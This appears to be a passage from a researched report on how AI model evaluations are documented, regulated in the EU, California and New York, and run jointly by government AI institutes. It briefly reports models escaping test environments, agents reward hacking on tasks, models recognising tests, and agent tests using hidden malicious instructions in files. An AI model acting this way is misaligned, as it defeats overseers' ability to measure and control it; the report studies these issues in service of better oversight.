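Within a month, on 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself.

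In November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped from their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

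These incidents happened during evaluations, so the record of the test is also the main evidence about the incident. An investigator would want to know what network access the evaluator gave the model, whether anyone changed the environment partway through, and when staff first noticed something unusual. A Model Report written for a product launch would not necessarily include any of this. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent information requests so far and was assessing the replies.

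### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places additional duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside California's law, regardless of its capabilities.

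Large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They also publish a transparency report before they release a new model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes this report as a summary of the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments. Developers also state in the report how far third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that these summaries are confidential.

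All of these are summaries, so they mostly document results. The framework is a partial exception because the company publishes its approach to testing beforehand, which works somewhat like a very loose pre-registration. The company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its commitments, but it writes those commitments itself. A promise to "conduct rigorous evaluations" is much harder to break than a promise to report every prompt the evaluators tried, so a company wary of penalties has a reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

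New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The differences noted in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) include a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules. That office could presumably require more detail about evaluations than the Act does.

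According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish any material change to their framework, with the justification, within 30 days. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, as California also requires. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The guide also advises companies to keep an "evidence file" of evaluations, approvals and support for their public statements, though it does not present this as a duty under the Act. The advice is sensible because a company accused of misleading the public about a test will want to show how it ran the test. Liability may lead companies to keep better process records than the reporting rules do, but their lawyers would prefer not to share them.

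New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November. The state has also set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will help review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Several states are adding audits. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that included third-party audits, and SB 53 left them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026 the same governor signed two bills that bring audits back in another form. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their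 independence, transparency and integrity. A similar Illinois law, effective at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance. These laws will give more auditors a reason to ask for a developer's test logs, though whether the logs exist will depend mostly on the developer.

### One evaluation filed in two places

Suppose a large developer has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it in the EU and California. Before release, it tests the model on 40 hacking tasks. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model solves at least half of them.

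The evaluators try three scaffolds. The model solves 12 tasks with the first, 15 with the second and 22 with the third. The third result is 55% of the 40 tasks, which is above the limit. Reviewers then read the transcripts and decide that four of the 22 successes were reward hacking. The final score is 18 out of 40, or 45%, and the company releases the model without the extra safeguards.

| Record | EU, if the company signed the Code | California |
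|---|---|---|
| Final score of 45% | In the Model Report, for the AI Office | In the public report, in summary |
| The tasks and the scoring rule | In the Model Report | No specific requirement |
| Sample transcripts | At least five, chosen at random | No specific requirement |
| The final scaffold | In the Model Report, as part of the elicitation | No specific requirement |
| The two weaker scaffolds | Arguably a key decision, available on request | No specific requirement |
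| The four disqualified successes | Arguably part of the scoring, and a key decision | No specific requirement |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | In the Model Report, with any reports they wrote | In the public report |

The most important decision was to disqualify the four successes, because this lowered the score from 55% to 45%, across the 50% limit. With only 40 tasks, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so neither score is clearly different from 50%. A European official who read the Model Report carefully would have a fair chance of noticing both problems and could ask for the transcripts. If the five random samples missed all four disqualified runs, which is quite likely with 40 tasks, the official would have to rely on the company's description of its scoring.

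A reader in California might see only the true statement that the model scored below the company's threshold. If the company left out the disqualifications to hide the original 55%, the state might argue that the report was misleading, but someone would first have to discover the omission. Anyone can read the California report, however. The EU's Model Report is more detailed, but it goes to the AI Office in confidence, and the Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

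A company that had not signed the Code would still have to give the AI Office the documentation in Annex XI and show in some other way that its evaluation met Article 55.

### Federal guidance and voluntary promises in the US

The US has no federal counterpart to these laws, and President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to replace state rules with a uniform national policy. In January 2026, however, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. The draft divides the work into three stages: defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed at the end of March, and as of early December NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

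The draft starts with objectives, so it covers decisions that the state laws mostly omit, such as why an evaluator chose one benchmark over another. But its scope is narrower than that of the laws, because it deals with automated benchmarks and concentrates on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability, meaning whether a system performs consistently, as a separate objective. The International Network's guidance is similarly limited and excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

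The August 2026 draft of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes a four-stage method for an organisation to design an assessment for its own purposes. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. This resembles the common structure Carro and colleagues hope for, which leaves the choice of method open. But if each organisation fills its Blocks with its own concepts, two assessments could share an outline and still be hard to compare.

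NIST also runs a "zero drafts" project, in which it writes early versions of possible standards, including one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. The drafts are not currently binding, and NIST passes them to private standards bodies that can change them freely. If a draft becomes an accepted standard, it might eventually help define phrases like "standardised protocols" in laws elsewhere.

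In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these agreements as voluntary and reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

The pledge on outside auditors that six companies signed with President Trump in September is part of a broader White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent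 committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The structure is sound and would be familiar to bankers. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor could comply with either a detailed file or a two-page letter. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could still decide what an audit file should contain.

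### What surveys of the rules have found

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, compared the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024), focusing mainly on interoperability. The comparison was published before the EU finished its Code and before California or New York passed their laws, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

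For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. They proposed a template for reporting context such as who the auditors were, what access they had and what protected the integrity of the process. Some newer rules cover part of this context. SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outsiders took part, and the EU's Model Report describes the access that evaluators received. Neither disclosure amounts to a record of how the evaluation changed while it was under way.

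### Should the law specify methods?

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave methods open. Evaluation changes faster than laws do. A statute that named a leading benchmark in 2023 might now require companies to run a saturated test. It probably wouldn't have covered reward hacking by agents, or models that recognise when someone is testing them. A fixed list of tests also gives developers something to train for. The Code allows for alternative methods that achieve equal or superior safety outcomes more efficiently.

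La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic, which supported SB 53, welcomed the law's reliance on disclosure instead of prescriptive technical requirements. But the company wanted future rules to require more detail about safety tests, according to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*.

Flexible requirements let each company decide how much detail is enough. One developer may describe its elicitation in ten pages and another in a sentence, and both may believe they have complied. Regulators can object, as the AI Office has begun to do, but they do so one company at a time and mostly in private. This may lead to confidential understandings with each developer, which would help the AI Office but do little for an auditor in Illinois.

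A law can specify what evaluators must record without specifying how they test, so these two positions conflict less than they seem to. The number of attempts, the runs an evaluator abandoned and the date of any change to the scoring are worth recording for almost any test, including future ones. ISA 230 works in much the same way for financial auditors.

New York nearly adopted such a rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The National Law Review's guide to the final Act lists no such duty. Under the earlier wording, a record detailed enough to replicate a test for help with biological weapons would itself be dangerous,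 and a record could meet the standard without explaining why the evaluator chose the procedure. But the wording set the same standard of detail for every large developer and would not have needed rewriting each time the benchmarks changed.

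## How much of their process do published evaluations document?

Published evaluations document very little of their process, as far as anyone has measured. The laws in the previous section mostly let companies decide how much detail to give, and evaluators usually publish a score with only some of the settings behind it. Researchers who study the public record have mainly counted settings, descriptions and other result documentation, because there are few public process records to count. An evaluator who doesn't publish the temperature is unlikely to publish the prompts they discarded, so process documentation probably has even larger gaps than result documentation.

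### Most published results lack basic settings

The largest count comes from Evaluation Cards, the reporting cards that Reuel and colleagues fill in automatically from existing collections of results. In June 2026 their corpus covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. The results came from the output of common harnesses, public leaderboards and volunteers.

The team sorted these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For each one, they checked whether the record gave the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent tests, they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits. At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results included an evaluation plan or run limits.

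Even the 1,763 combinations that passed this check may be hard to repeat, because it did not cover the prompt, the random seed or the hardware. A score can still be useful when the temperature is unreported, as Epoch AI's trials with GPQA-Diamond showed. An unreported length limit is often more serious, because it can hide that answers were cut off.

Reuel and colleagues also measured how well the record describes each benchmark, using 28 fields such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of these filled, or three out of 28. Most of the fields come from a card that a language model compiles from the benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card had 93% of the fields filled, and the rest had 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so the 10.7% probably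 reflects how many cards exist more than how well benchmark authors describe their work.

A score of 93% is also the maximum, because two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark. One records whether the benchmark is still maintained. The other is a link to a pre-registration, the closest thing in the corpus to a measure of process documentation. The lack of links is weaker evidence than it seems, because the project apparently depends on evaluators to supply them and the project's tool was new in June.

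A well-described benchmark can still have badly described runs. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 26 of the 28 fields filled, so a reader can find out what it measures. But 98% of its 5,079 results lack a basic setting, so the reader usually can't find out how evaluators ran the test.

In 180 cases, both the developer and a third party had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' records. Developers know their own settings and could have filled in more, but part of the difference may come from how results enter the corpus. A harness saves its settings automatically, while a company's announcement of a new model often gives only the score.

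By November 2026 the corpus had grown to 134,652 combinations. According to *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the live site of the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, 78% of them left something undisclosed. The fall from 96.5% is not good evidence that reporting has improved, because the definition changed. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight set-up items, including the harness version and the number of attempts, but an item counts as disclosed if any one of several fields is filled in. A record can now pass on sampling settings without giving the temperature. The check also skips the number of attempts unless the record indicates that the test involved an agent, so an evaluator who leaves out that information can also leave out the number of attempts without it counting as undisclosed.

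### When two organisations test the same model

Missing settings cause the most trouble when two organisations publish different scores. The June corpus gives three figures for how often this happens, each with a different denominator.

| What the researchers counted | How many | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% have results from only one party |
| Pairs with results from more than one party | About 900 | 7.2% have scores more than 5% apart on at least one metric |
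| Groups of scores from different organisations on the same metric | 181 | 51.9% have scores more than 5% apart |

Here 5% means 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The 7.2% and the 51.9% describe much the same disagreements. The 7.2% amounts to about 65 pairs and the 51.9% to 94 groups, since one pair can have several metrics. The percentages differ because there are only 181 groups, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs have no metric that two organisations both scored. Those pairs count as having no disagreement, so the 7.2% makes agreement look much more common than it is.

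The 51.9% figure is the better guide to what happens when two organisations do score the same thing. But it covers only 181 groups, and people may be more likely to re-test a model when they doubt the first score, so it does not show that half of all published scores would change if someone else ran the test.

Some of the 94 disagreements may also not be real. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so even the six-point spread in Epoch AI's trials would count as a disagreement. The software matched benchmark names correctly 77.4% of the time in a hand-checked sample, so it may sometimes compare two different tests.

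Some differences between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, although the standard error on 500 problems is less than two percentage points. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Fuller records would probably show quickly whether they did.

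### Tests of agents have the thinnest records

Scores for agents depend heavily on the scaffold and the budget, so their records should be the most detailed, but they seem to be among the least detailed. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not decide which score to cite.

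They then examined 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. They scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully it specified the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks such as MMLU averaged 0.66. Only the agent papers were scored on the harness, but this does not explain the gap, because they would average 0.36 without that score.

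None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, which would have given some indication of how many attempts were behind a score. None fully specified the software environment either. Several named a version, but the software can change while the version name stays the same.

One person scored all 12 papers, and a second scorer might well have given a few different marks. The papers are also older than much current practice. The paper that introduced SWE-bench scored only 0.20, partly because it predates most of the scaffolds now used with the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in how the papers described their methods, but no false statements.

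*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) found similar gaps in a larger survey of 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about pipelines (systems that chain several steps around a language model). Of these papers, 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked a record of the intermediate steps. An outsider needs that record to find the kind of reward hacking that halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

Gaps in documentation predate agent evaluations. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 benchmarks with 46 recommended practices and found that most did not report statistical significance. Carro and colleagues cite its finding that 17 of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results. This figure is now mainly of historical interest. It describes benchmarks, whereas the Evaluation Cards figures describe individual results, so comparing the two can't show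 whether practice has improved since 2024.

### Reports on frontier models

An auditor would normally start with the long reports that developers and outside evaluators publish on individual models, which contain more information than leaderboards and benchmark papers. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 of these reports, released between October 2023 and February 2025, on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

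| Component | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| Procedure | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, such as how evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| **Overall** | **0.86** |

The 1.10 for justification is less respectable than it looks because the reports mostly gave general reasons and seldom explained specific choices of method. A process record would add those explanations.

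Only seven reports mentioned the evaluators' access or resources, and only three mentioned integrity. Those three mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all scored zero on integrity. Readers had little information beyond the organisation's name to judge an evaluator's independence.

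Scores varied within companies as well as between them. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest score overall. The scores measure thoroughness, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is a narrower and more detailed study of later reports. It used a reporting checklist called STREAM to assess the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the information. None of the reports met the other seven, which included an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the company's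 conclusion. The last two would be process documentation.

The reports documented individual tests less thoroughly than the combined total suggests. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19 for its best.

One of the tests, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, illustrates why a setting may need an explanation. OpenAI said it used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% on that version, so a reader might conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not that the easier version might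 fail to distinguish the two models.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so other companies had probably published less. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for system cards from 2026. Carro and colleagues examined recent system cards without scoring them and found that developers justified their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity.

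### Private records may be fuller

All these studies count only what is public, and a developer may have kept a careful log of every prompt without publishing it. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed that at least some companies hold more than they release. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems, accepts that private records "may be much denser" but points out that they don't help people who have to rely on the public ones. An auditor with good access might therefore find better documentation than these figures suggest, but an academic or a company choosing a model would not.

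The Evaluation Cards corpus is also far from representative. It overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models, and it draws heavily on leaderboards, which often list little more than a model and a score. Details missing from the corpus might have been published elsewhere, such as a temperature setting in a developer's system card that nobody had added. In November, third parties accounted for 92% of the combinations, so the headline figures mostly describe third-party results rather than AI companies' own reporting. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats an empty field as "a claim not made", not as an error.

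Reuel and colleagues also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of quality. Readers could just as easily mistake a low score for proof of careless work. A benchmark paper that scored 0.20 may describe careful work by people who did not think to write down their settings.

### Why evaluators leave so much out

Nobody has measured the causes directly, but small sets of interviews and the researchers' observations during scoring suggest several fairly ordinary explanations.

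Lack of time is one reason evaluations go undocumented. Some of the ten experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a conflict between thorough evaluation and companies' wish to release models quickly. Writing up a test leaves less time for running it, and small organisations have the least time to spare. But deadlines explain why evaluators omit the reasons for their choices much better than why they omit settings. The test harness already has the temperature in a file, for example, so publishing it takes almost no effort. Moghadasi and Ghaderi made two open-source agent programs save a record after every run by adding about 30 lines of code to each. The reason for dropping a prompt, however, may exist only in someone's memory until they write it down.

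Commercial incentives probably also affect how much of their process developers disclose, not just which benchmarks they report. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers hold back details of elicitation because those details are commercially valuable or could help attackers. Academics have similar but weaker incentives. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that authors leave out the cost of agent tests because reporting it would make their results look expensive.

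Developers grant third-party evaluators access voluntarily, so an evaluator who hopes to test a developer's next model is in a weak position to insist on publishing the terms on which they tested the current one. This may be part of the reason every third-party report scored zero on integrity. Another reason, as one of the experts explained, is that some evaluators think the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work.

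Most reporting templates ask evaluators to re-enter by hand information they have already put in a system card, and Reuel and colleagues note that such documentation has not been widely adopted in the past. A large developer may now have to describe the same test in a system card, an EU Model Report and a Californian transparency report, so a fourth document would be unpopular.

The most important cause of sparse documentation may be that few readers insist on more. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have limited time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the reports are more useful to other evaluators. The policy staff interviewed for Evaluation Cards likewise wanted clear takeaways. Evaluators who write for these readers gain little by documenting details such as abandoned prompts.

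A regulator with legal powers could change this, because a company that expects to be asked for its reasons has to write them down, whatever the deadline. The European Commission could not enforce the EU's documentation duties until August 2026, and all the reports and results counted here, except the November update, predate that.

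## What happened when separate institutions tried to test AI models in a shared way?

When government institutes first tested the same model side by side, their scores differed by several points even though their methods looked alike on paper. They found the causes by exchanging code and logs. In later exercises they agreed on most of the setup in advance, which saved time, but they still disagreed about what counted as a safe answer.

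The International Network, whose guidance the drug company's evaluator followed, ran three of these exercises under its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| When | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore (US only for the languages) |
| Reported February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, with Japan and Australia each repeating one language; UK for hacking |
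| Reported July 2025 | Four unnamed models, with two more as judges | Fraud and data leaks by agents in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

Canada and Kenya also joined the two later exercises, in which much of the work was translating prompts and checking answers.

### The same method on paper, different scores

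For the 2024 pilot, the institutes chose old benchmarks that were probably saturated, because they wanted to study the process of testing together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but the US got 96.4% and Singapore got 89.9%.

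The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model reason. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The UK's score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the US score, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the set-up may still have a small real effect.

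Nobody needed a record of anyone's reasons to solve this. A full list of settings, with the code and logs, would have been enough.

The results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, are better evidence of the need for process documentation. The institutes measured F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of words in the model's answer that are correct) and recall (*R*, the share of words in the correct answer that the model includes) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie", precision is 2/4, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Instructions about format can therefore change a model's score even when its comprehension stays the same.

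The UK gave the model basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The scores differed because the UK tested the model with a plain prompt and the US used a prompt it had tuned, not because of a bug. The institutes reported the full range of results, and a reader who wants to use the 82.7 needs to know how much work went into the prompt.

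The pilot also led the institutes to discuss filing plans before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Agreeing on the set-up in advance

For the second exercise, the institutes settled all the prompting for the hacking tests at the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review and saved time afterwards. The exercise was an easier trial of interoperability than the pilot, because one institute ran most of each strand and there were fewer differences to reconcile.

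The remaining disagreements were mostly about grading. Singapore used one language model to judge answers in all ten languages, and native speakers at the institutes checked its decisions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages, reaching 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese.

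Most often, the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user.

Human reviewers also ran into problems of context. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt involving the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* therefore no longer tested for misuse, because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

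For the third exercise, the institutes used two judges instead of one, added labels for problems such as invented content, and kept the judges' ratings off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers.

### What counts as a pass?

The third exercise tested agents, and the institutes found it harder to define success. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of task in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Some tasks were harmful, and the agent passed by refusing them. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent had to ignore or refuse. The rest were harmless but ambiguous or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent failed these if it refused outright.

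An agent also failed the ambiguous tasks if it could not operate the tools. Execution failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. The overall pass rates, which averaged about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other, therefore reflected trouble using the tools as well as unsafe behavior. France's institute found a single pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and wanted separate figures for each kind of task.

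Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's reviewers suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Disagreement with the human reviewers rose to 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, humans failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The humans also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. When a case was unclear, some reviewers chose pass or fail anyway and others marked it "not applicable".

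That last habit can change a score. The first agent's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, possibly because France left out the tasks marked "not applicable" while Canada counted them in the total.

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes later jointly tested how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use, to further investigate the problems they had seen in this exercise (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

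### Hidden differences in a shared baseline

Three members ran the hacking tests in the third exercise. One was a regulator, the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). All three started from the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. They then changed one setting at a time on two open models, called E and F.

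Most of the changes made little difference. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. When evaluators removed the Python tool, for example, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead.

Temperature did matter for Model E, whose average score on one benchmark fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive. But evaluators had used two other settings, top-p and top-k, to stop Model F from choosing unlikely words, and had left Model E unrestricted. The shared baseline was therefore not quite the same for both models, which may explain much of the difference in sensitivity.

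The summary of key findings then mistakenly describes F as sensitive to temperature and E as largely unaffected. Readers can spot the mistake because the detailed results are in the same document, but outsiders cannot re-run the test to confirm it because both models are anonymous.

The evaluators also found faults in the tasks. One prompt referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search suggested that technical problems had affected 40% of Model F's failed attempts on that benchmark and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways, so these figures don't show how many failures the faults caused.

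Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no improvement, even though Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. But in the UK institute's simulated cyberattack, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so an evaluator can't safely reuse a token limit from someone else's test. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks first, setting the limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task is solvable.

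### Joint tests by the UK and the US

The UK and US institutes have also tested the same models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results side by side. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also tested OpenAI's o1 independently, but worked together on methods and interpretation.

The two institutes tested Claude on different hacking tasks. On the UK's 14 "apprentice" tasks, the new model solved 36% within ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 29%. On the US's 40 tasks, the new model solved 32.5% and the best reference model solved 35%. Each gap amounts to a single task, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Readers can work this out because the institutes published the number of tasks and attempts.

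The institutions also published several awkward details of the process. Staff had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage. The UK corrected some severe errors after running the full test set, and counted some wrongly formatted answers as correct. Disclosing these details is useful because changes made after seeing the results can introduce bias.

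In July 2026 the UK and US governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results under both institutes' names, without attributing any test to either institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

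The institutes disclosed two important differences in how they tested the models. They switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do but is less informative about what the public can get from it. They also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from one benchmark and had a wider margin of error. A single set of results is easier to read than two, but it doesn't show whether the institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately.

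### What the Network agreed on and left open

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and report each evaluation separately with the elicitation they used. Evaluators should also explain and justify their methods and choices so that others can replicate the work, which comes fairly close to asking for process documentation.

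The members left five questions open:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the model could cause harm?
- What should evaluators prioritise when money and time are short?
- What information should they share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models?

By July, members had published papers on three of these, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's paper covers what to share, and Singapore's covers testing systems. France's paper, on priorities, advises evaluators to first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision.

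None of the three papers was about templates, although templates matter a great deal for interoperability. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare, but it might have had no place to record the suspicion that agents seemed safer in Farsi only because they were less capable.

### Comparable scoring, flexible prompts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July with a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It calls for comparable scoring but allows different prompts for different purposes.

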